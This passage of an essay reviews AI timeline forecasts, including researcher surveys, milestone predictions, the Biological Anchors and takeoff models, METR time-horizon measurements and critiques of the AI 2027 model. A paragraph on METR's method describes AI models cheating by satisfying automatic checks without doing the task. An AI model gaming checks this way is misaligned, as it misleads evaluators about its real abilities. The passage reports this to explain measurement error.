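The median is a practical alternative to the mean. If five researchers give HLMI a 2%, 5%, 10%, 80% and 90% chance of arriving by some year, the mean is 37% and the median is 10%. A confident minority can pull the mean up in the early years, and a sceptical minority can hold it down in the later ones. The median therefore starts lower than the mean and ends higher, which makes the combined forecast look more certain. Adamczewski used the median but had very low confidence that it was an improvement.

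He also pooled the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight, treating them as two wordings of one question:

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The published 50% date for FAOL is 2116, slightly later than in Adamczewski's table.)

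Pooling accounts for almost all of the move from 2047 to 2073. When Adamczewski applied his method to HLMI and FAOL separately, the 50% dates stayed close to the published ones. The year 2843 results from averaging split opinions on FAOL. For years such as 2080 and 2100, one large group gives probabilities near 0% and another gives probabilities near 100%, so the mean cannot reach 80% until most of the sceptics' probabilities have risen.

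Replacing 2047 with 2073 as the date researchers "really" expect would be a mistake, because nobody was asked the pooled question, and a date between two answers decades apart may describe hardly anyone's view. Adamczewski argues for pooling because people will quote a single number whatever the analysts do, and it should not be whichever one suits the writer. He would rather they quoted two points on the curve, 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103. Even those two points don't show how widely respondents disagreed. For 2048, a quarter of them gave a chance below 1% and another quarter gave a chance above 60%.

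### Checking the milestones

Forecasts of HLMI can't be checked yet, but AI Impacts also asks about narrower tasks, and some of the dates forecast for those have passed. The 2016 and 2022 medians below, and the verdicts up to 2023, come from Alexander. Forecasts in the 2023 round were on average one year earlier than in 2022, so the table gives a 2023 date only for tasks that stand out.

| Milestone | 2016 round | 2022 round | 2023 round | What AI had done |
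|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | – | Done in 2019 |
| Write simple Python programs, such as a sorting routine | 2026 | 2025 | – | Done in 2021 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | – | Done in 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021–22 | 2027 | By 2033 | Not done by 2023, so the 2016 date was too early |
| Match the top competitors in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2051 | 2027 | – | Probably done; AI reached gold-medal standard at the school-level Olympiad in July 2025 |
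| Prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal | 2066 | 2037 | – | Claimed in 2026 |
| Build a payment-processing website from scratch | Not asked | – | By 2028 | Probably done; AI wrote over 80% of Anthropic's merged code in May 2026 |
| Solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | Not asked | – | About 2054 | Claimed in September 2026, unverified |

The two entries marked "probably done" rest on indirect evidence. The evidence for the Putnam entry is that an AI won gold at the Olympiad, which is a different competition. The evidence for the entry on building a website without help is code that engineers at Anthropic asked for and reviewed, so the AI did have help. Still, both dates look more likely to prove too late than too early.

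In the 2016 column, researchers' forecasts were too early for laundry-folding and much too late for mathematics. The mathematics forecasts are the largest misses in the table. The 2022 respondents had already corrected much of that error, with forecasts 24 years earlier for the Putnam and 29 years earlier for publishable theorems.

### Did the 2016 respondents know something?

When Alexander graded the 2016 answers in 2023, he was impressed. He counted six milestones that had come sooner than the median forecast and six that had come later or were overdue. (His table seems to show seven or eight in the second group, depending on whether a miss of half a year counts.) Respondents had also given 90% confidence ranges, and by his count only one milestone had fallen outside its range. AI had not yet beaten the best humans at the video game Angry Birds, which respondents had been 90% sure it would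 do by then.

The 2022 answers changed his mind. AI Impacts asked the same questions of the same kind of researcher, nearly all of them new to the survey, and kept every old milestone on the list even if AI had already passed it. AI had beaten champion poker players in 2019, yet the median respondent in 2022 expected this in 2027. Respondents expected AI to write simple Python programs and sort unfamiliar objects into classes in 2025, although it had done both in 2021. Nine milestones came earlier than the 2022 forecasts, and none came later. Respondents had given eight of those nine less than a 10% chance of coming as early as they did.

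Respondents might reasonably have assumed that nobody would ask about something that had already happened, and so have read the question as meaning something harder. But as Alexander points out, their forecasts were just as far off for five milestones that had not yet been met when the survey closed. His judges ruled that ChatGPT, released about three months later, met all five. Respondents had expected them to take four, five, five, nine and ten years. They also predicted the order of progress poorly, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between how soon they expected AI to do a task and how soon it did.

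Alexander concludes that many people give a number of years that sounds right rather than a date they have worked out. "Hard but not impossible" sounds like five or ten years away, whatever year it is. If AI reaches a milestone in 2023, people who said "seven years" in 2016 look prescient and people who said "three years" in 2022 look too cautious, though neither group had any special knowledge. Over the six years between the rounds, the predicted date for the typical milestone moved three years later. It would have moved six years if respondents had repeated the same number of years, and not at all if they had kept to their original dates.

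His tables contain further support that he doesn't mention. In the 2016 round, 15 of the 32 median dates fall in 2026, exactly ten years ahead. In the 2022 round, 16 of the 32 fall in 2027, exactly five years ahead. Reading an unfamiliar passage aloud in a human-sounding voice, assembling any Lego set and working out the physics of a virtual world have little in common, yet all three had a median of ten years in 2016 and five years in 2022. The longer forecasts are round numbers too. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first round, reports median forecasts of a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of FAOL after 50, 100 and 200 years.

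Alexander's grading is inconsistent, though this doesn't vindicate the respondents. His first table marks two milestones as achieved, transcribing speech as well as a human and reconstructing a scene from video, but his second marks them as still open. If AI had achieved them, the 2022 respondents missed two more milestones. If it hadn't, only four milestones, not six, arrived earlier than the 2016 respondents predicted, and their errors balance less evenly.

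He shows that the 2016 respondents' good results are weak evidence of skill, but he doesn't show that they had none. They did expect AI to manage poker and essays before Top 40 songs and new theorems. The shift from ten years to five for so many tasks also means people had noticed AI speeding up, even if they expressed it in round numbers. But the fact that researchers got the high-school essay right to the year isn't a reason to trust their date for HLMI as much.

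### The Millennium Prize forecast

Respondents in 2023 gave AI a 50% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, or a similar problem, by about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids move. Mathematicians have not yet confirmed the solution.

If the solution holds up, it came about 28 years before the survey's 50% date. We can't tell from that date how badly the respondents missed, because it doesn't give the chance they assigned to the first three years. Someone who spread her probability over a century might have given those years 5%, and events with a 5% chance do happen. But this would be the third mathematical milestone reached earlier than forecast, after the Putnam and publishable theorems. Three such misses would suggest that researchers misjudged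 mathematics in particular, perhaps because they assumed that what makes it hard for people also makes it hard for machines.

If the solution fails, the forecast will be open again, since 2054 is still 28 years away.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel a similar question, whether AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the most optimistic quarter of the experts gave this an 81% chance, while the least optimistic quarter gave it 30%. Substantial help is much easier to achieve than an unaided solution, so these forecasts are less optimistic than they look next to the 2054 date. OpenAI's claim would settle the question if it is confirmed.

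### Who answers, and who doesn't

Nine out of ten people invited to the latest round did not take part. This would bias the results if the people who replied held different views from the rest. AI Impacts tries to prevent this by paying respondents, sending many reminders and describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress". In 2023, 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few people can have quit because they objected to the questions.

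AI Impacts also looked up details of people who hadn't replied. Women took part at about two-thirds of the usual rate, but they made up only a tenth of those invited. People who had taken their first degree in Asia were somewhat less likely to reply, and those who did reply expected HLMI earlier, so a balanced sample would give a slightly earlier date. These checks only cover things that can be looked up, such as gender and education, so they can't rule out that people with strong views on AI timelines were keener to answer.

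A more serious gap is the shortage of respondents from the leading AI companies. AI Impacts finds its respondents through academic conferences and journals. Portfolio reports that the survey team thinks company researchers are probably under-represented, because their employers publish less and less in those venues. According to Wladawsky-Berger, leaders of those companies expect human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. If their researchers agree, the survey's date is later than the field as a whole expects.

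The effect on the average would be modest. Suppose company researchers should make up a tenth of the sample, the survey missed all of them, and every one would give HLMI a 90% chance by 2042. Adding them would raise the average for that year from 50% to 54%. The loss of information matters more than the loss of balance, because these researchers have seen unreleased models. But they also have money and reputations at stake in the answer, so their absence removes a source of bias too.

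Some critics object to the questions themselves. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who argues that asking researchers for the probability of human extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens it. Asking for the year of HLMI could similarly encourage people to treat it as an event with a date. However, respondents who disagree can answer 0% or name a year in the far future, and the average wait of 784,000 years for FAOL shows that a few named very distant years.

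In the *FAQ*, Grace writes that there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable, and that they should prompt more careful analysis rather than be acted on as exact numbers. She argues that the survey is still useful because any policy on AI already assumes something about the future, and the guesses of thousands of informed people are often better than a policymaker's unstated guess. The survey is also the best available check on claims about what "AI researchers" think. It shows that the field neither regards human-level AI as centuries away nor expects it by 2030.

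## Checking forecasts built from models and trends

Somebody who calculates a date has to write down the inputs, unlike a survey respondent, who can name a date without giving reasons. Other people can then check the forecast before its date arrives by replacing each input with what has happened since and seeing how far the date moves. This can reveal years in advance that a forecast is going wrong and which part is causing the error.

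### How Biological Anchors works

The best-known calculation of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), written when she was a researcher at Open Philanthropy. She estimated when somebody could afford to train "transformative AI", which she defined as AI that would make the world economy grow about ten times as fast if people used it wherever it was profitable. An AI could match people at most cognitive work and still fall short of this target, though writers usually treat her result as a date for AGI.

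The calculation compares the computation needed to train such an AI with the computation available to developers, both measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Scott Alexander notes in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train.

Nobody knew how many FLOP transformative AI would need, so Cotra made several guesses from biology, which she called anchors. One started from the computing power of the human brain. Another used all the computation that animals' nervous systems had performed during evolution. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, she divided 90% of her probability among the anchors and kept 10% for the chance that all of them were much too low.

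The supply of computation grows because companies spend more and chips get cheaper. Better algorithms also let developers train an equally good model with fewer FLOP. Multiplying the FLOP by this gain in efficiency gives effective compute. If effective compute grows at a constant rate, the wait is easy to calculate:

> Years to wait = orders of magnitude still needed ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth in effective compute)

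An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. If effective compute grows tenfold every year, it gains one order of magnitude a year, so a gap of 12 orders of magnitude takes 12 years to close.

For each year, Cotra's full model calculates the probability that the affordable effective compute would be enough, given her spread of guesses about how much is needed. It also assumes that growth in compute eventually slows, because spending on AI can't outgrow the economy forever. The probability reaches 50% in the early 2050s.

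Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published a successor in 2023 that added a feedback loop in which AI does part of the research that improves AI. In *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten reports that Davidson expected AI to take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Alexander also reports that Davidson's changes moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

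### Which input was wrong

In 2025, John Crox published a report card on Davidson's model that used newer growth figures from Epoch AI. Alexander applies it to Cotra's model as well and finds that both forecasters came close on how fast companies would increase their spending and how fast computation would get cheaper. That is impressive in Cotra's case, since she wrote before the boom in data centres. Both ignored the trend towards longer training runs. Their worst error was on algorithms, which they expected to become 30% more efficient each year, while Epoch AI estimates 200%, or a threefold gain.

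The formula shows how much this one input matters. The table assumes a gap of 12 orders of magnitude, chosen only for illustration, and uses Epoch AI's figure of 3.6 for yearly growth in actual computation.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Yearly growth in effective compute | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times (Cotra and Davidson) | 4.7 times | 18 years |
| 1.7 times (the main study Cotra used) | 6.1 times | 15 years |
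| 3.0 times (Epoch AI) | 10.8 times | 12 years |

Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other major part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown of programs that classify images. They found that by 2019 developers needed about 44 times less computation to match AlexNet, the leading program of 2012. The amount needed had halved roughly every 16 months, which is a gain of 1.7 times a year. Cotra assumed slower progress because researchers had been working directly on image classification but could not work directly on the efficiency of an AI that did not yet exist.

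That adjustment adds a little under three years in the table. The remaining gap of nearly four years comes from the study itself, so Cotra's date would have been too late even if she had used its rate unchanged. Alexander thinks this gap arose because matching AlexNet had become an easy task, with most of the obvious improvements already made. Later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks.

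Epoch AI's estimate of a threefold gain is uncertain. *Takeoff speeds update*, an audit of Davidson's model from early 2025, points out that the estimate rests on few data points and mixes different tests. The estimate also can't separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training data. If the true gain were twofold, the wait in the table would be 14 years.

The audit appears to be the report card that Alexander discusses, although its growth figures are slightly higher than his. Davidson's forecast of computing power looks worse in the audit than in Alexander's summary. By default, training compute in Davidson's interactive model grew about 1.9 times a year, before a small allowance for better chips, while the audit estimates that it actually grew four to five times a year. Effective compute grew 2.5 times a year in the model and about 12 times in reality. On these figures,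 underestimating algorithmic progress explains only about half of the model's shortfall, and underestimating growth in computing power explains the rest.

The same model can give a very different date when other people choose the inputs. Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) forecast some of the quantities that Cotra had used. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* put the superforecasters' answers into her model and got a median of about 2090 instead of 2050. Most of the difference came from their slower forecasts for the price of computation and for spending on the largest training run. Both price forecasts were already wrong when the comparison came out, but Cotra's was closer, and the actual price was outside the superforecasters' 90% range.

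### The requirement that nobody can check yet

Growth rates are only half of the calculation. *Takeoff speeds update* also changed the amount of effective compute that Davidson thought full automation would need, and reported the effect of each change separately:

| Inputs changed | Date of full economic automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Growth rates | Late 2034 |
| Compute requirement | 2032 |
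| Both | Late 2028 |

(Full automation here means that AI could do every task people did for pay in 2020, at a competitive cost and after at most a year of adapting the work. The audit puts Davidson's original date at about 2040, three years earlier than Alexander does.)

Together, the two changes move the date about 12 years earlier. This is less than the sum of their separate effects, because faster growth saves less time when less growth is needed. An error of four orders of magnitude in the requirement moves the date by ten years if growth is 2.5 times a year, but by less than four years if growth is 12 times a year.

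Changing the compute requirement had the larger effect, but the evidence for that change is weaker. Davidson originally put the requirement at 10³⁶ FLOP with 2022 algorithms. The audit estimated that the AI of late 2024 could do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research and had been trained with roughly 10²⁷ effective FLOP. Davidson had assumed that going from 1% to 100% automation takes six orders of magnitude more effective compute. Starting from 2.5% leaves a little over five, which puts the new requirement at 2 × 10³² FLOP.

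By the audit's own account, the 2.5% is hard to ground in data. The figure comes from a test of research engineering and interviews with researchers. The answer isn't very sensitive to it, since starting from 1% raises the requirement only to about 5 × 10³². The assumption of six orders of magnitude matters more. In the audit's pessimistic scenario, the distance is eight orders of magnitude, the requirement rises to 10³⁵ and progress also slows, so full automation arrives in about 2036.

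Some of the audit's own forecasts can now be checked. In its central scenario, leading AI companies' revenue would rise three- to tenfold in 2025, and the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI rose nearly fivefold. In its fast scenario, AI could do every task by the end of 2026, and would conclusively beat human researchers or reach the maximum score on almost every older test by about the end of 2025. By then AI had passed the human baseline on RE-Bench but was still far from the maximum on FrontierMath. These results count against the fast scenario, but they don't show whether the central scenario or a slower one is more accurate, because revenue is weak evidence of how much computation full automation needs.

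*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that estimating the computation required was always the hard part, and that Cotra got it badly wrong. Multiplying several rough guesses can give a good estimate, but only if every guess bears some relation to the truth. If five such guesses are each off by a factor of two, in random directions, the errors partly cancel and the answer is typically off by a factor of four or five. The critic takes the evolution anchor as a sign that Cotra's guesses didn't meet this condition. Over 90% of the anchor's computation comes from nematodes, tiny worms whose nervous systems have little to do with how human intelligence evolved.

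Alexander replies that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel, so dropping them and keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the date. The worms therefore did little harm to the result, but his reply doesn't answer the broader objection, because the remaining anchor is also a guess about how much computation it takes to train a mind. Alexander says the anchors match how far AI seems to have come since 2020 and how far it seems to have left to go, but that is only an impression. Until such an AI exists, reviewers can use data to correct the forecast's growth rates, but they can only argue about how much computation training it would take.

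Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI* judged Cotra's method the best available for a single estimate but noted that it had little track record. A follow-up on the same site recommended using the method to set bounds on AI timelines rather than to pinpoint a date. That advice has held up, since Cotra shortened her own median to 2040 in 2022, and her published model is still useful for showing how much each assumption matters.

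### How METR measures a time horizon

Another approach is to measure what AI can do and extend the trend, which avoids guessing how much computation AGI needs. The most widely used trend is METR's time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates it from over a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained and has a clear goal that a computer can check.

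METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. For some tasks it has to rely on expert estimates or on the time a tester took. It then has each AI model try every task six times and fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

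> Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^β)

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon (the task length at which its chance of success is 50%), and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve passes 80%. It is always shorter than the 50% horizon, at a quarter of the length if β is 1 and a tenth if β is 0.6.

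A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and AI is usually several times faster than people at tasks it can do. The model has an even chance of success on such tasks on average, but its chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR looked at how GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

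Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists METR's values for recent models, as they stood on 6 October 2026. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

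Between GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon doubled but the 80% horizon hardly moved. The intervals are so wide that the difference could be chance, and METR finds that the two horizons have followed very similar trends over the years. Still, in early 2026, someone who needed reliable work could have read the same results as showing almost no progress.

### From 16 hours to a month of work

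In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks and found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a recent doubling time of roughly four months. Forecasts that extend the trend depend heavily on which doubling time they use.

On 8 May 2026, METR published an estimate that the Mythos preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. To get from 16 hours to a working month, about 167 hours, the horizon would have to grow 10.4 times, or 3.4 doublings. The preview's 80% horizon, 3.1 hours, would need 5.7 doublings to reach a month.

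| Doubling time | Growth per year | 16 to 167 hours (50% success) | 3.1 to 167 hours (80% success) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 17 times | 10 months | 17 months |
| 4 months | 8 times | 14 months | 23 months |
| 196 days | 3.6 times | 22 months | 37 months |

Counted from May 2026, the dates range from March 2027 to June 2029. The choice of success rate affects the dates about as much as the choice of trend, but forecasters often quote a month-long horizon without stating the success rate.

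The starting point is uncertain too. METR warns that its present tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. When a model succeeds at nearly all of them, the few long tasks it fails largely determine the curve. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours, a factor of 11, which is slightly more than the factor between 16 hours and a working month.

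Small decisions in the analysis also start to matter. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in the part of the curve fitting that prevents extreme shapes. Fixing it in March cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected older models less. The effect on the trend is modest. If a two-year series with 89-day doublings ended 20% lower, the doubling time would rise to about 93 days.

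Cheating, where a model satisfies the automatic check without doing the task, is harder to correct for. METR looks for cheating with language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to change the scores. If a model passes a task in four of its six attempts and reviewers reject two of the passes, its success rate falls from 67% to 33%. Because there are few long tasks, a handful of these decisions can change the estimated time horizon considerably, and any cheating that reviewers miss makes the estimate too long.

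Errors in the human completion times affect forecasts less. METR thinks these times are probably too long, because the people it hires don't know the project as well as an employee would. If every time were double its true value, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time wouldn't change. The forecast date for a month-long horizon would be one doubling time later.

As of 6 October 2026, the latest update logged on METR's page was from 8 May, so its chart had no figure for GPT-6 Astra or other models released after that date. The chart therefore can't yet show whether the fast trend has continued.

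### How trend forecasts have done

Forecasters who extended these trends in 2025 and 2026 were too cautious in the cases that can be checked so far. After GPT-5 came out in August 2025, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) forecast that the horizon would double around every 170 days for the next two years. Starting from METR's estimate for GPT-5 at the time, the horizon would have reached about 7 hours by May 2026. Starting from METR's later estimate of 3.6 hours, based on the larger set of tasks, it would have reached 11 hours. Both figures are below the "at least 16" hours that METR reported.

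AI progress outpaced the trend even sooner for a different kind of horizon, which measures how long a problem an AI can solve without writing out any intermediate reasoning. One team's median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that this horizon would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The team then tested GPT-6 Astra, released that September. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that the model's horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes, though it could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour because Astra solved nearly everything in the test. Even 8 minutes is above the 7 minutes forecast for 2028.

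The fast trend may not last. *METR Time Horizons* estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027. It argues that developers have been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its attempts succeed. Reinforcement learning once used very little of the computation in training, so developers could increase it much faster than their total supply of computation. Once it takes up a large share, it can grow only about as fast as the total. The argument is plausible, but forecasts that relied on the older trend since 2024 would have predicted far too little growth.

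The horizon also depends on the kind of work, and METR expects it to vary by several orders of magnitude across different kinds of economically valuable work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, AI will have a 50% horizon of years to decades and a 90% horizon of hours or days. METR has found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. A month-long horizon on METR's tasks would therefore be strong evidence about AI's ability to do well-specified programming, but weak evidence about its ability to do most office jobs, which depend on other people and on knowledge of earlier work.

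### The AI 2027 model and its critics

The forecasting model behind *AI 2027* extended METR's trend to predict when AI would surpass the best human coders. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, June 2025) examines the model's roughly 300 lines of code. Its author, a computational physicist writing under a pseudonym, claims no expertise in AI and concentrates on how the model works.

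Much of the dispute is about the shape of the curve. In one version of the model, the time horizon doubles at a steady rate. In another, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, the next takes 4.5 and the one after that 4.05, and the sum of all the doublings, however many there are, is 50 months. After 50 months the horizon is infinite. This happens wherever the horizon starts, so the present ability of AI hardly affects the date:

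| Starting horizon | Time to a 167-hour horizon, steady doublings | Time with each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 47 months | 31 months |
| 1 minute | 66 months | 38 months |
| 1 second | 96 months | 43 months |

(The first doubling takes five months in every case.)

If AI could only do tasks that take a person one second, instead of 15 minutes, the accelerating curve would predict the same milestone just a year later. A forecast that changes so little when the starting point is 900 times lower depends mostly on the choice of curve.

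Some acceleration is plausible. An AI able to do everything people can do would have no limit on the length of its tasks, and steady doubling never reaches that point. The skills needed for a two-year project may differ little from those needed for a one-year project, so later doublings could be easier. But neither argument shows that the acceleration has already begun, or that 10% is the right figure. METR found that steady doubling fitted the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a curve that becomes infinite at a fixed date. The faster growth since 2024 could be the start of such a curve or a one-time change of pace.

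A year of data can't show whether the horizon is growing at a steady or an accelerating rate. In March 2025, the best model's 80% horizon was about 15 minutes. By May 2026, it would have reached 1.7 hours if it had doubled every five months, or 2.2 hours on the accelerating curve. METR's figure for that month was 3.1 hours, above both. METR's intervals are far too wide to detect a half-hour gap between the curves, but the two curves reach a horizon of one working month 16 months apart.

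Other commentators accepted parts of the critique but disagreed about what followed from it. *The practical value of flawed models* agrees that the accelerating curve is suspicious, and its author had already set the chance of it to about zero when experimenting with the code. But it defends using flawed models when people have to make decisions anyway. *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* argues that titotal is right to probe the gaps but in several places asks for too close a match between the model and past data. The AI 2027 forecasters replied that publishing their model lets others see their reasoning and improve on it, and that they know of no better model.

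The defence is reasonable, since the critique was possible only because the code was published. But a formal model can make a weak forecast look stronger than it is. Paul Samuelson's economics textbook projected for years that Soviet output would overtake America's, and readers would have been better off without that projection.

The authors didn't treat the model's output as their own forecast either. Its two variants gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for an AI that surpasses the best coders. Eli Lifland, who worked on the model, had a personal median of 2030, partly because he thought the model might rest on a confusion or leave something out. Daniel Kokotajlo, another author, can't have got his forecast from the model, though the model may have supported his view. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since* records that his median for AGI was about 2050 in early 2020, 2030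 in November 2020 and 2027 by December 2022, more than two years before *AI 2027* appeared.

Lifland published a revised model in June 2025. By titotal's account, it addressed some of the objections but left most unresolved. Corrections prompted by the criticism helped move Lifland's own median forecast for AGI from 2031 in April to 2033 in July.

The group later replaced it with the AI Futures Model, which combines effective compute with METR's trend. The model uses time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an "Automated Coder" would need. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added evidence from AI companies' revenue and from how much AI speeds up their staff's work. The group's dates moved slightly earlier, and its confidence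 rose somewhat. The added evidence makes the model less dependent on a test that can no longer measure the best systems. However, the three measures aren't independent, because an AI that gets better at coding will do longer tasks, speed up its developers and bring in more money at the same time.

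## Explaining why forecasts come too early or too late

Researchers and critics have proposed about a dozen causes of error in AI forecasts, mostly to explain why human-level AI has not arrived when predicted. Nearly all of these explanations fit the AGI forecasts whose dates have passed, but that is weak evidence for them. Until AGI arrives, any forecast whose date has passed must have been too early, so any theory that forecasters are too optimistic will fit. An explanation is more believable if it also predicts which forecasters will be most wrong, or on which tasks.

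### Incentives to promise

*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Melanie Mitchell, 2021) describes a cycle of "AI springs" and "AI winters". A breakthrough leads researchers to predict rapid progress, and governments and companies invest heavily. When progress stalls, the funding stops. In 1984 the AI researcher Drew McDermott warned that if self-driving vehicles failed to appear within five years, funding could collapse and everybody would rename their projects. A winter began about five years later. When Mitchell finished her doctorate in 1990, people advised her to leave the words "artificial intelligence" off her job applications.

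Companies have to please shareholders as well as funders. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have over a million fully self-driving cars within a year, and several carmakers had set 2020 as their own target. None of them had met their targets when Mitchell wrote in 2021.

Attention may matter as much as money. Marcus argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that short timelines gave AI companies free publicity and made them rich on a promise they have not kept. He directs much of his criticism at people who fear AI and wanted to slow it down. If he is right, a short timeline can spread because it benefits the companies, even when the forecaster was sincere.

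If incentives make people predict AGI too early, those with the most to gain should give the earliest dates. In the corrected version of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's database, AGI researchers did give near dates much more often than people outside AI and futurism. But people who already think AGI is near are more likely to work on it, so the belief may have come before the incentive. Incentives should also make people give earlier dates in public than in private. AI researchers in general did this, but AGI researchers did not.

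Armstrong and Sotala discuss a more specific version of the theory, in which researchers favour dates 15 to 25 years away because these are near enough to make their work seem important but too distant to be proved wrong during their careers. They found weak evidence that experts preferred this range, but non-experts seemed to favour it just as much. That comparison relied on the misread spreadsheet column, and the corrected figures fit the theory better. The theory still doesn't explain why the leaders of today's AI companies give dates one to three years away, which are soon enough for them to be proved wrong during their careers.

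Recent evidence suggests that incentives explain only part of the error. Todd found that over the past 18 months company leaders' forecasts were a little too early, while those of superforecasters and the public, who had much less money at stake, were too late by the widest margin. Incentives also don't easily explain Shane Legg's 2008 forecast that AI would pass human level in the mid-2020s, because he had no AI company to promote until he co-founded DeepMind two years later. Mitchell quotes the forecast as an example of optimism about AI, but by 2026 it looked either somewhat early or about right, depending on the definition of human level.

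Mitchell also expected the cycle of AI springs and winters to continue, but no winter has come in the five years since. Muehlhauser's history of the field gives another reason to doubt the cycle, since he found only one clear wave of optimism about AGI before the 1990s.

Sceptics have incentives too. Brooks runs a company that makes mobile robots for warehouses and factories, and he compares them favourably with driverless taxis that need remote staff. He also predicts that walking humanoid robots, which could compete for some of the same work, will remain too unsafe to work near people through 2035 unless someone invents new mechanical systems. Marcus, a well-known critic of AI, has a reputation to protect and may grade his own predictions generously. He counts 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct. A long timeline can also suit people inside the field, as it did the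 researchers at Lake Como in 1972 who thought it too early to discuss the social effects of their work.

These motives don't show that any of the forecasters is wrong. Brooks has an interest in the robot business, but he also co-founded a company that has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes, so he knows how cluttered floors cause problems for robots. A motive is a reason to check a forecast more carefully, but the forecast still has to be judged on its merits.

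### Forecasting without feedback

Armstrong and Sotala's main theoretical argument is about the task of forecasting AI, not the forecasters' motives. They use psychologist James Shanteau's list of the conditions under which experts judge well. Experts do better when problems repeat, when they can break a problem into parts or analyse it objectively, and above all when they soon find out whether they were right. Weather forecasters find out the next day, but nobody who forecasts AGI has ever seen it arrive. The only condition Armstrong and Sotala found clearly favourable was that people expect AI forecasts to contain errors.

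A lack of feedback could make forecasts far too early or far too late, so it doesn't explain why dates would be too early in particular, although people often cite it for that. If forecasters lack feedback, we should expect their dates to vary widely and to shift with irrelevant details. The surveys fit this very well. In 2023, asking researchers for a year instead of a probability made their HLMI date 17 years earlier.

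One person's forecasts can change just as freely. Mitchell quotes Claude Shannon as saying in 1961 that he confidently expected, within 10 or 15 years, something "not too far from the robot of science fiction fame". By 1963 he thought that machines outsmarting people were a long way off. Nothing that happened in those two years could have shown which view was right.

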